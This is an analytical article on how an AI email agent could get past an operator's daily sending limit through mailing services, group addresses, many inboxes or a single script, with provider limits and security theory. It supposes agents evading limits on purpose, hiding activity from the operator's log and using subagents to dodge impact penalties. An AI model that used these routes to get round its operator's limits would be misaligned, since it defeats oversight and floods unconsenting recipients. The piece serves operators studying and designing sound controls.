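# How AI agents can evade mass-messaging restrictions through intermediaries

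## What do limits on mass messaging restrict, and who enforces them?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output carries out actions such as sending an email. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent more fully as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. Such a system can run with little or no human oversight. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its permissions.

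Mass messaging means sending the same or similar content to many recipients who did not each ask for it. Email companies limited it long before AI agents existed, and their rules apply to an agent that sends through an ordinary account. The agent's operator may add a stricter rule. These rules can fail when the message goes through an intermediary, which is any service, account, person or other agent that delivers a message the agent started.

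Suppose an agent answers a small company's email, and its operator allows it to write to 50 recipients a day. The agent also has a list of 20,000 addresses, and its task would go better if it reached everyone on the list. Writing to them directly would take 400 days.

### From a tool call to an email

A language model on its own produces only text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes how a program turns that text into action. The operator's program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model may respond with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For a tool named send_email, the arguments might be an address and the body of the message. The program reads the call, runs code that passes the message to an email server, and returns the result to the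 model, which then writes an answer or makes more calls. A single response can contain several calls, and the cycle can repeat until the task is done.

The sending account's provider then passes the message to the company that runs the recipient's mailbox, and either company can refuse it. Phone carriers can similarly block or slow text messages on their own networks.

Operators single out mass messaging because its mistakes are hard to repair. A company cannot retrieve 20,000 emails from other people's inboxes the way it can correct a wrong entry in its own database. In its 2026 request, NIST asked about progress on undoing an agent's unwanted actions and, separately, about risks to people who are not using the agent. The recipients of mass messages are strangers who never agreed to deal with the agent, and some of them will complain. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, spam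 reports can lower the reputation of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) and make its future messages more likely to land in spam. After enough complaints, the company's invoices may no longer reach its customers.

### Limits in the software around the agent

The operator can stop a message most easily after the model has produced the tool call and before the program has run it, for example by requiring a person's approval. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes this arrangement for Claude, the company's AI model. Once a user has connected a Gmail account, Claude by default asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, Claude can do these things without asking, unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

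Counting an agent's actions automatically takes less work than having a person check them. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a counter that tracks tool calls within a single run or across a series of runs, either for a particular tool or more broadly. But one call can reach many people. Google lets a program address up to 500 recipients in one message from a Workspace account, the kind it sells to organisations. If an operator set a limit of 50 calls a day, intending to limit the agent to 50 people, the counter would still allow it to message a list of 20,000 addresses in 40 calls.

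A limit's effect also depends on which tools it covers. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists separate tools for sending, replying and forwarding, so a counter on the sending tool alone would miss replies and forwards. When an agent reaches a tool's limit, LangChain by default blocks only that tool. The run continues with every other tool available, unless the operator has set it to end at that point.

### Limits on the sending account

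Email providers also limit sending, and their limits apply equally to agents and people. According to Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails*, an ordinary Gmail user gets an error after addressing more than 500 recipients in one email or sending more than 500 emails in a day, and can send again within 1 to 24 hours. Google applies several limits at once to Workspace accounts, over a rolling 24 hours.

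Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, limits the number of daily recipients for each mailbox and for the organisation as a whole. *Recipient Rate Limit Increase to 10K for Office 365 and Exchange Online* (Chew, 2012) announced an increase in the mailbox limit from 1,500 to 10,000 recipients a day. The newer organisation-wide limit, described in *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (Microsoft, 2025), caps outside recipients per day at 500 × *n*^0.7 + 9,500, where *n* is the number of email licences the organisation has bought. Each extra licence therefore raises the cap by slightly less than the one before.

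| Account | What the provider counts | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gmail | Messages | 500 |
| Google Workspace, one user | Messages | 2,000 |
| Google Workspace, one user | Recipients, counted again for each message | 10,000 |
| Google Workspace, one user | Recipients outside the organisation's main domain | 3,000 |
| Google Workspace, one user | Different recipients | 3,000, of whom 2,000 may be external |
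| Exchange Online, one mailbox | Recipients | 10,000 |
| Exchange Online, organisation with 1 licence | Outside recipients | 10,000 |
| Exchange Online, organisation with 100 licences | Outside recipients | 22,059 |

Google's limits use different units, which are easy to confuse. Five messages to the same ten addresses count as 50 recipients under one limit, but as ten under another that counts each address only once. Automatically forwarded mail has a separate allowance of 10,000 messages and doesn't count toward the daily sending limit.

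The Workspace limits are a real obstacle to an agent that puts 500 addresses in each call. After four messages it has reached 2,000 different outsiders, and the account cannot send again for up to 24 hours. The limits are much less effective against an agent that exceeds its operator's limit by a smaller margin. It can still email 2,000 outsiders a day, which is forty times what the operator allowed and enough to finish the list in ten days.

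Providers set their limits so high because many ordinary organisations send a lot of mail. One reader of Chew's announcement, for example, worked for a school district that needed to reach the parents of about 40,000 students. Microsoft later planned a further limit on each mailbox's outside recipients, but dropped it and kept the two older limits. *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) attributes the decision to customers' complaints about the trouble the new limit would cause them. For newsletters, Chew referred customers to specialist mailing services, which vet their customers in their own way. Account limits also depend on the checks that providers make at sign-up, because a new account would come with a new allowance.

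### One address, many recipients

When a sender writes one message to a group address, the provider's server sends a copy to every member of the group. Google suggests that ordinary Gmail users who keep reaching their limit put all their recipients into a Google Group and write to the group. This only helps if the group counts for less toward the limit than its members would individually.

Chew gave Exchange customers the same tip and said that a group in the organisation's shared address book counts as a single recipient. The University of Windsor's *Exchange Online Limits* explains that if a user keeps a group in personal contacts instead, each member counts separately. A reader at a community college asked in a comment on the announcement whether a spammer could load a list into the address book and email everyone on it.

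The organisation-wide limit partly addresses that worry, because Microsoft counts outside recipients after expanding every group, including nested groups, into individual people. One message to an address-book group of 1,000 outsiders therefore counts as one recipient towards the mailbox's limit and 1,000 towards the organisation's. Some traffic is exempt, including automatic replies and email notifications from Microsoft's own cloud applications, such as SharePoint and Teams.

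### Limits on the recipient's side

The recipient's mailbox provider judges incoming mail largely by the domain it comes from. It doesn't see the agent's tool calls or know the operator's rule.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all messages from the same primary domain together, so a company that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain for promotions has reached the threshold. A sender who reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, special requirements have applied since 5 May 2025 to domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com consumer accounts. Yahoo does not publish a number, and its *FAQs* refer only to "a significant volume of mail".

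All three companies require bulk senders to authenticate their mail in three ways:

- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM is a digital signature that lets the receiving server check that the domain's owner sent the message.
- DMARC ties those checks to the address the recipient sees, and tells the receiving server what to do with mail that fails.

Microsoft sends non-compliant bulk mail to the junk folder and may later reject it, and Google stepped up its rejections from November 2025. But authentication only establishes where a message came from, so an agent that writes from its operator's properly configured account will pass whether or not recipients want the message.

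Complaints come closer to measuring that. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* also sets the limit at 0.3%, as a share of the mail that reaches the inbox. Microsoft's Outlook.com policy gives no figure. If all 20,000 of the agent's messages reached Yahoo inboxes, 60 complaints would reach Yahoo's limit.

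Google may still deliver mail from a sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3%, but that mail becomes less likely to reach the inbox, and the sender loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. These penalties come after people have already received the messages they complained about. Google can act earlier because it also tracks volume. It warns in its guidelines that it may slow mail from a domain that suddenly sends a large amount with no history of doing so.

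Google and Yahoo also require bulk senders to include a one-click unsubscribe option in their marketing mail, which can spare recipients later messages but not the first. Google's rules cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, not Workspace accounts, so most of a list of business contacts could fall outside them.

### Rules about actions and rules about outcomes

Providers' limits apply to an account, an organisation or a domain. A rule about the agent itself has to come from the operator, who can restrict either actions or outcomes. An action-level restriction limits which tool calls the agent may make, or how many, such as 50 emails a day. An outcome-level restriction limits what the agent may bring about by any means, such as the number of people who receive a message because of the agent.

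A limit of 50 has the same effect under either rule if the agent writes to each person separately. But suppose it sends one email to an intermediary, which delivers the message to all 20,000 people on the list. The agent then has 49 emails left for the day under the action-level rule, but has exceeded the outcome-level limit by 19,950 people.

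## Why does a limit on an agent's own sending fail to limit what reaches people?

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on secure programming, distinguishes between a program's permissions and its authority. Permissions are the actions the program may perform directly, while authority includes everything it can cause, whether directly or through other programs it may interact with.

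In Miller's example, only a program called Alice may write to a computer's password file, but another program, Bob, may send Alice messages. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests, Bob has the authority to change the file without having permission to, and neither program has broken a rule. Bob's authority depends partly on Alice's behaviour, so a list of Bob's permissions would not reveal it. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined Miller's informal terms mathematically.

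The small company's agent is in Bob's position. Suppose one of its 50 daily emails can trigger a delivery by a mailing service, a company or program that stores a list of addresses and sends one message to all of them. If the service holds the company's 20,000 addresses, the agent has permission to send 50 emails but authority to reach at least 20,000 people, and a counter on its sending tool counts only the emails it sends itself.

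### Why the intermediary goes along

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

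The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considered making the compiler refuse every file in the system directory, but that would turn away people with legitimate access. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare's engineers then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler would not need to use its own licence to write to it.

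Recent work usually puts the AI agent in the compiler's place as the confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who isn't allowed to open a salary database and asks an agent that is. The agent becomes a confused deputy if it opens the database for the employee on the strength of its own permission. In mass messaging, the agent takes the employee's place and the mailing service becomes the deputy. The agent isn't allowed to write to 20,000 people, but the service is, and it sends the messages at the agent's request.

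The comparison isn't exact, because sending to long lists for customers is a mailing service's ordinary business. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) distinguishes legitimate delegation from a confused deputy by whether the requester was entitled to cause the action, rather than whether the requester could have performed it directly. A payment gateway passes this test when it moves money for a customer with no direct access to the banking system, because the customer was entitled to cause the payment.

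For the agent, the test's result depends on what the operator meant by a rule of "50 emails a day." The mailing service made a legitimate delivery if the operator meant 50 uses of the sending tool, but it was a confused deputy if the operator meant 50 people. The service can't determine which meaning applies because the agent's request doesn't include the operator's rule.

Limits can get lost in the same way between two agents. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can check who is calling but not what the user originally allowed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*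 (2026) traces such failures to the receiving agent's assumption that someone has already approved the request, and notes that the same pattern can defeat processes that don't involve AI.

### Sealing the agent in

An operator might try to cut the agent off from intermediaries altogether. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines the closely related problem of running a program so that it cannot pass its user's data to anyone else. The simplest rule that would work is to forbid the program to call any other program, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data.

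A weaker rule, which Lampson called transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. Under this rule, every service the agent can reach would have to follow the operator's sending limit, or the operator would have to trust it not to help the agent exceed that limit. An ordinary mailing service whose provider doesn't know about the limit meets neither condition.

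Lampson also described covert channels, which are features that can carry information although nobody designed them to. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can read a message from the slowdowns. Blocking every such channel may take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for users who can accept some leakage: capping how much information a channel can carry. A cap helps protect secrets, because leaking a database a few bits at a time takes a long time. It is far less useful against mass messaging, because if the mailing service already holds the message and the addresses, a single bit meaning "send now" is enough to reach all 20,000 people.

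### Counting recipients instead of calls

A graph can represent this arrangement, with the agent, the services and accounts it can use, and people as its nodes. Each arrow means that one node can cause the next to send a message, except for the last arrow on each path, which represents delivery to a recipient. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) uses a similar graph to record which agents have delegated tasks to which others, so that software can check it before allowing an action.

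The operator's limit caps only the traffic from the agent to its email account. The agent's reach is the number of people its messages get to by any route. The cap therefore controls reach only if every route includes that step and nothing later in the route multiplies the messages.

Amplification measures that multiplication. It is the number of recipients reached for each action counted against the limit:

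amplification = recipients reached ÷ actions counted

An agent that writes to people individually has an amplification of 1. If it puts 500 addresses in each call, its amplification is 500. If it makes one counted call to a service that sends to 20,000 addresses, its amplification is 20,000.

An operator who wanted to average 50 recipients a day could allow a call that reaches 20,000 people only once every 400 days. Lowering the daily limit from 50 calls to ten, or even to one, would still let the first mailing reach all 20,000.

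Amplification also multiplies along a path. If one email goes to 20 accounts and each account forwards it to a separate group of 1,000 people, the message reaches 20,000 people without any single node handling a long list. For an agent with several routes, total reach is at most

*n*₁*a*₁ + *n*₂*a*₂ + *n*₃*a*₃ + …

where *n* is the number of actions the agent takes on a route and *a* is the number of recipients reached by each. The total can be smaller, because the routes may reach some of the same people. A limit on the email tool fixes only *n*₁. If the agent contacts the mailing service through a separate tool that the operator's counter ignores, it can reach the whole list with no counted actions at all, and the amplification is infinite.

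### Can anyone check every path?

Leaks would be easier to find if an operator could list every path in advance. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether a permission can leak.

They represented a system as a table. Each row is a subject (such as a running program), each column is an object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands can check the table for certain rights and then change it by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

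The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for a square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol on that square and the state of the machine. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every table and set of commands.

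This result doesn't prevent an operator from checking one particular system. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it only obliges engineers to consider restricted or individual cases. They found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they admitted such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is. Without commands that create subjects or objects, safety is always decidable, but the computation may be too slow to be useful. Miller complains that readers often take the theorem to mean that nobody can ever do the calculation.

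Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) reached a more encouraging result the same year in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showing that the time needed for a check can be proportional to the size of the system. The result applies to the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph and allows only four kinds of change. A subject can take rights from a node, grant rights to a node, create a new node, or remove its own rights.

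*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) shows that in a graph made up entirely of cooperating subjects, one subject can obtain another's right whenever a chain of take or grant links joins them. The links can point either way, because two cooperating subjects can pass rights in both directions. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* points out that checking for such a chain stays fast even if subjects can create any number of new nodes. So an agent's ability to open new accounts doesn't make its system impossible to analyse. Harrison and colleagues' problem is hard because they allowed almost any set of rules for changing rights.

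Neither result directly answers the operator's question, because both are about who can acquire a right. An agent that uses a mailing service doesn't acquire one, since the service sends the messages with its own rights. A check could correctly show that the agent will never gain permission to email 20,000 people, even while the agent is emailing them through the service. The models cover this kind of indirect access only if an analyst thinks to add it. Bishop describes additional rules for information that moves without any transfer of rights. Under one rule, a subject that can read from one node and write to another can pass information from the first to the second, much as a mailing service does.

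Bishop also notes that a real system is secure only if its model is safe and the system implements the model correctly. An email agent's operator has a more basic problem because much of the graph lies outside the company. The operator knows the agent's tools, but may not know that a supplier's inbox automatically forwards messages to a mailing list. A computer could quickly trace every path through a complete map of fixed connections, so in practice the operator's incomplete map is a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

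One way to deal with unknown intermediaries is to assume the worst about them. Miller calls this a topology-based bound because it considers only who can contact whom, and assumes that any permitted contact might happen. It catches every path within the map of permitted contacts, but also rejects many harmless arrangements. Under this bound, an agent that can email one colleague can reach everyone the colleague can email, so the operator would have to forbid email altogether. Miller favours a tighter bound that also uses the known behaviour of some of the programs, such as a mailing service's refusal to accept lists of people who haven't consented. An operator who relies on that refusal needs the service to keep its policy and apply it properly.

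### Why closing one route leads to another

The graph shows which routes exist, but whether an agent takes one depends on how it chooses its actions. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of the "nearest unblocked strategy" describes what happens when a designer forbids an action but leaves the goal behind it in place. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained technical ideas, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a new drug. When they penalise forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so. After further penalties, it plans to pay humans to give people the drug, and then to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

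Each new plan resembles the previous one because the agent chooses it from the remaining options to serve the same goal. The later plans also work through intermediaries.

Arbital lists three conditions under which designers should expect this pattern: the system searches for actions that serve its goal, it has more nearby alternatives than the designers can list, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. The article contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where a designer who bans the centre square can check all the others and confirm that none is equivalent to it. An operator who bans bulk email can't make a similar check of every form, account, service and person that might pass a message on.

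The third condition applies less strongly to mass messaging, because "contact no more than 50 people" is much easier to specify than human happiness, even if it is hard to enforce.

In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that ad hoc penalties looked hopeless, but expected reasonable designers to avoid systems that needed them. That may be true of an AI's basic goals, but such patches are already common for everyday permissions. LangChain's tool-by-tool counter is one example.

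A more careful designer might penalise the agent's effect on the world instead of banning particular actions. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, showed how this can also fail in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's reward to discourage it from changing too much or gaining too much power. Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The designers measure its power by how easily it could reach a red one. In one version the penalty is

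max(0, *V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*₀))

where *V* is the value to the robot of heading straight for the red button, *s* is the current situation and *s*₀ is the starting one. *V* rises as the robot gets closer to the red button. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one, so the robot has to take a long detour to avoid the penalty.

But the robot can build a second robot, a subagent, and send it down the short route. The formula measures only how easily the original robot could reach the red button, and that robot hasn't moved, so the penalty stays at zero. The original robot does have to give up some control, because if it could order the subagent onto the red button, the formula would count that as its own power. The subagent doesn't need to be intelligent, and Armstrong notes that it could even be a rolling boulder.

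These are constructed examples, and not every version of the penalty fails in them. One that punishes a loss of power still works when the robot would have to give its own legs to the subagent. But a counter on tool calls has the same weakness that the subagent exploits, because it too measures the agent rather than the effects on the world. A scheduled mailing resembles the boulder. Once the agent has set it up, the counter has nothing more to register, and the agent may not be able to stop the mailing.

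### Evasion, convenience and misreading

An agent can exceed the intended limit without trying to defeat it. Suppose the small company's agent uploads its list to a mailing service on the first morning. It may have understood that the operator wanted to protect people from unwanted email, and chosen the service to get around the limit. It may have looked for the quickest way to finish the task without considering the limit. Or it may have read "50 emails a day" as a rule about its sending tool and believed it was complying.

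All three explanations can produce the same tool calls, so the operator can't tell from the log which is correct. This also makes it harder to judge real incidents, such as those in 2026 in which agents posted to public sites. The operator could learn more by changing the conditions. If the operator removed the limit and the agent still used the mailing service, convenience would be a likely explanation. If the operator changed the rule to "contact no more than 50 people by any means", an agent that had misread the original should stop, while one trying to evade the limit would look for another route.

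In March 2026, Anthropic drew similar distinctions among the reasons its coding agent, Claude Code, might take unauthorised actions. Overeager behaviour and honest mistakes correspond roughly to convenience and misreading. A misaligned model, which pursues its own goal, is closest to deliberate evasion. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this last cause in practice, though it tested every released model for it. It tuned its automated check to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing.

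Anthropic's fourth cause was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file, web page or tool output that the agent reads. An outsider then intends to evade the limit, even if the agent does not.

Yudkowsky's argument applies even to an agent that has no wish to evade the limit. Any search for an effective action can lead to the nearest permitted alternative, so an agent that only wants to finish its work may behave much like one looking for loopholes. The agent's motive matters more when the operator tries to fix the problem. Clearer wording can correct a misreading, and may be enough for an agent that took the easiest route but generally follows instructions. It offers little protection against an agent that understands the rule and wants to get around it.

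### Is a leaky limit still worth having?

An imperfect limit can still be useful, because it might make mass messaging harder or force the agent to leave evidence that somebody notices. Snyder's "conspiracy" number measures part of this difficulty by counting the fewest subjects that must act for a right to move from one place to another. By that measure, a route that needs only one automated service is easier than one that also needs a new account and a hired person. A limit that closes the first route therefore makes mass messaging harder, even if the second stays open.

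A limit on direct sending may not add much work for an agent trying to reach many people. Suppose that setting up a mailing service takes 30 tool calls and starting the delivery takes one more. The agent can then reach 20,000 people with 31 calls, instead of the 20,000 it would need to write to each person separately. An efficient agent would use the service even without a limit, so the limit mostly adds work to a method the agent would avoid anyway. The setup work also hardly changes with the length of the list, so it is trivial per recipient.

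Using an intermediary can also leave less evidence in the operator's log. An agent that writes to everyone individually leaves 20,000 entries there. One that uses the service may leave 31, only one of which starts the delivery. The service probably has fuller records, but the operator has to know to look there. Lampson noticed a similar problem with confined programs. A customer can see the wrong results when a program does its job badly, but usually has no sign that it has leaked data. Mass messages differ from such leaks because they eventually produce complaints.

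The idea that a block can make an agent reconsider has better support. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when the automated check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval. This suggests that a refusal would stop many evasions that result from convenience or misreading. But Claude Code's check assesses whether an action is harmful, while a sending counter only records how many calls the agent has made. No published study seems to examine what agents do when they reach a sending limit and a mailing service is available.

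The software developer Simon Willison notes that the check in Claude Code would still have allowed the action in 11% of cases. He considers it better than asking people to approve every few steps, because they soon start clicking "OK" without thinking.

High amplification makes such a failure rate harder to accept. If a check missed 11 of 100 attempts to message a list of 20,000 people, it would block 1.78 million of the 2 million messages but let 220,000 through. Each successful attempt would reach 400 times as many people as the operator intended.

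A limit on direct sending is most dependable when the agent isn't looking for another route. If a software fault makes it send the same reply to one customer over and over, the limit will stop it after 50 emails.

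## What happens when an agent hands its list to a mailing service?

Mailing services call a mass mailing a campaign. To run one, the small company's agent needs an account, a message, a list of recipients, and a declaration that they agreed to be contacted. The agent then starts the campaign or schedules it for later. The service sends the messages and tracks complaints and bounces (messages that fail to arrive).

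Agents can do much of this with tools. The marketing service Klaviyo connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside software. Scalekit's *Klaviyo MCP* lists 263 tools for agents. One imports up to 10,000 contacts per call, so an agent can import the company's 20,000 addresses in two calls. Others add up to 1,000 contacts at a time to a mailing list, attach a template to a campaign, and send the campaign to its whole audience.

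The operator's limit misses almost all of this:

| Step | What the agent does | What the limit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Signs up, or uses the company's existing account | Nothing |
| List | Uploads addresses in batches | Nothing |
| Consent | Ticks a box or marks contacts as subscribed | Nothing |
| Message | Writes a template and attaches it to a campaign | Nothing |
| Sending | Starts the campaign or sets a time for it | Nothing, or one email if the agent writes to someone who starts it |
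| Bounces and complaints | Nothing, because the service collects them | Nothing |

A counter that covered every tool would register these calls, but the agent makes few of them. By Scalekit's figures, the total is 27: two imports, 20 additions to a list, three calls to prepare the message and two to send it. If the contacts are already on a list in the account, the agent needs about five.

The consent step relies on what the agent declares. Workato's *Mailchimp Campaign Management MCP server* describes a connector that adds people to Mailchimp, another mailing service, with whatever subscription status the request supplies. A stricter method, called double opt-in, sends each new contact a confirmation email and nothing more until the person clicks a link in it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends this method in its *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*. If double opt-in were applied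 to the agent's list, 20,000 people would still get an email they hadn't asked for, but it would contain a request for consent instead of the agent's message.

### Checks before the first message

Amazon SES is a service that programs use to send marketing and transactional email. Transactional messages go to one person at a time, usually after that person has done something such as buying a product or resetting a password.

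AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)* explains that every new account starts in a "sandbox", where the customer can send up to 200 messages in 24 hours, at no more than one a second. Messages can go only to verified addresses and domains or to a test simulator. AWS describes the sandbox as a protection against both accidental sends and unauthorised use.

At 200 messages a day, the agent would need 100 days to send all 20,000. The rule about recipients matters more, because none of the messages would go out unless someone had verified the addresses on the list.

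To leave the sandbox, a customer tells AWS what kind of email it will mostly send and gives its website address. It also ticks a box agreeing to email only people who explicitly asked for its messages and confirming that it has a process for handling bounces and complaints. AWS gives a first response within 24 hours and may ask for more information. On the standard form, AWS doesn't ask for the list or evidence that anyone on it agreed.

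Approval raises an account's starting limits to 50,000 messages a day and 14 a second, according to *Getting approved for Amazon SES production access* by EmailDelivery.com, which sells email marketing software. At that rate, the agent could send all 20,000 messages in about 24 minutes. AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES* gives no standard figure and says the quota depends on the customer's use case. AWS may later raise the quota automatically for customers who send what it considers high-quality email, according to its *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas*.

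SES counts recipients rather than messages, so an agent can't reach more people within its quota by putting many addresses in one email. Each message can have at most 50 recipients, so the list needs at least 400 requests. These would be conspicuous in the operator's log if each were a separate tool call, but an agent that can run code could make them all from one script, and the log might then show a single call.

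Other services place fewer or different obstacles in front of new customers. Intuit's *How Mailchimp Prevents and Handles Abuse* explains that users must accept the terms of use when they open an account and again when they import contacts. Automated software, supplemented by human reviewers, monitors the content they create. These reviews could stop a campaign that looks like spam, but a polite and accurate message to people who never agreed to receive it may look the same as one to willing subscribers. Cloudflare avoids part of the problem by restricting its email service to transactional messages, though it plans to support marketing email later.

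### Registration for text messages

US phone carriers require more before a business can send its first text. According to Twilio's *A2P 10DLC registration overview*, businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers must register a brand (who is sending), a campaign (what they are sending and how they manage consent) and the phone numbers they will use. People at Twilio and an outside company check the information.

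Twilio announced that it would block all unregistered texts to US phones after 31 August 2023. Zavu, a messaging company, reports that AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon have blocked such texts themselves since 1 February 2025. A sender that wants to use this kind of number therefore can't avoid registration just by finding a less strict messaging company.

Price is not much of an obstacle. A business without a tax number can register as a sole proprietor for $4, plus $15 for campaign review and $2 a month. It gets one campaign and one number, with a limit of 1,000 messages a day on T-Mobile. At that rate, 20,000 texts would take 20 days. Dialpad's *Sole Proprietor Campaign Registration* explains that this class gives very small businesses a basic service while protecting carriers from spam.

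Registration is a stronger check than a tick box because someone examines the application and the carriers enforce the result. But it works much less well if the company has already registered, because an agent with access to the company's texting account can send from a number the carriers already accept.

### Checks after people complain

Once an account can send freely, the service relies mostly on bounces and complaints. AWS puts an SES account under review when its bounce rate reaches 5%, and may stop it from sending at 10%. The thresholds for complaints, in AWS's *Reputation metrics messages*, are 0.1% for a review and 0.5% for a possible pause. If AWS considered only the agent's 20,000 messages, the thresholds would work out as follows:

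| | Review | Possible pause |
|---|---|---|
| Bounces | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Complaints | 20 | 100 |

AWS lets customers keep sending as normal while their account is under review and they fix the problem, but it may pause the account immediately if the problem is very serious or keeps recurring. It sends notice of the review to the email address on the AWS account, which may belong to someone who has nothing to do with the agent. Mailchimp sometimes acts faster, suspending a suspicious account while it investigates a complaint.

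A mailing that takes 24 minutes would be finished before even a fast response. Bounces arrive sooner than complaints, but they reflect the quality of the list, not whether recipients consented. SES counts only permanent failures, such as an address that doesn't exist. An old or invented list would produce many of these, but a well-kept customer list would produce few, even if no customer wanted the message.

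An established account can also receive more complaints than a new one before AWS acts. AWS calculates the rates over a "representative volume" of email, which depends on how much each customer usually sends. Suppose that volume is 100,000 messages, made up of the agent's 20,000 and 80,000 earlier ones that drew no complaints. A hundred complaints about the agent's mailing would then be 0.1% of the total, enough for a review but well short of the 500 (0.5%) that could lead to a pause.

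### Group addresses and discussion lists

An agent may not need a mailing service if the company already has one group address for all its customers. A message to that address would count as one email under the operator's limit. SES would count the address as one recipient, because it defines a recipient as any address in the To, CC or BCC field.

The main barrier is that a group reaches only its own members. An agent with 20,000 addresses of its own would have to add them to a group, and an ordinary email tool doesn't let it do that. The owner of a discussion list, whose members write to one another through a shared address, can often also refuse messages from non-members or hold them until a moderator approves them. This is one of the few checks that let a person on the receiving side stop a message before it reaches everyone, but it works only if the owner has turned it on.

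### Email providers for agents

Some companies now sell email accounts for AI agents. One of them, AgentMail, complained in its launch announcement about the "restrictive rate and sending limits" of older providers such as Gmail, but it also limits sending. According to AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?*, an agent that signs itself up can send ten emails a day, and only to the person named at sign-up. Once that person verifies the account, the limit rises to 100 a day. The paid plans with published limits allow 1,000 or 15,000 a day.

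AgentMail advises heavy users to spread their email over many inboxes, for example by sending ten messages from each of 100 inboxes instead of 1,000 from one. It says this improves delivery and avoids the limits that mailbox providers place on individual addresses. An operator who counted each inbox separately might overlook the total.

Other providers differ in how much human involvement they require. Atomic Mail's *Terms of Use* (2026) let an agent register without human verification if it solves a puzzle that takes some computing power. The terms forbid unsolicited bulk email and hold the operator responsible for everything the agent sends. An inbox's sending limit rises with its reputation, but the company keeps the exact thresholds secret. MultiMail's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) requires every account to have a responsible human operator. The mails.ai *Acceptable Use Policy* bans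 bulk campaigns and allows only individual messages to people who already have a relationship with the sender.

These policies allow agents as customers but prohibit bulk mail. How well they prevent it depends on the technical limits that enforce them. Nylas limits an agent's account to 20 messages a day on its free plan. Its paid plans have no daily cap by default, although the customer can add one.

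InboxAPI has a tighter limit. Each account has five slots for outside recipients, and when all five are full, a new recipient can replace an old one only after five days of inactivity. Even if the agent replaced all five at every opportunity, it would need almost 55 years to reach 20,000 people. Because the limit applies to different recipients rather than messages, it comes close to restricting mass messaging itself. However, a group address would presumably fill only one slot, and email to other InboxAPI accounts is unlimited.

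### The company's own marketing account

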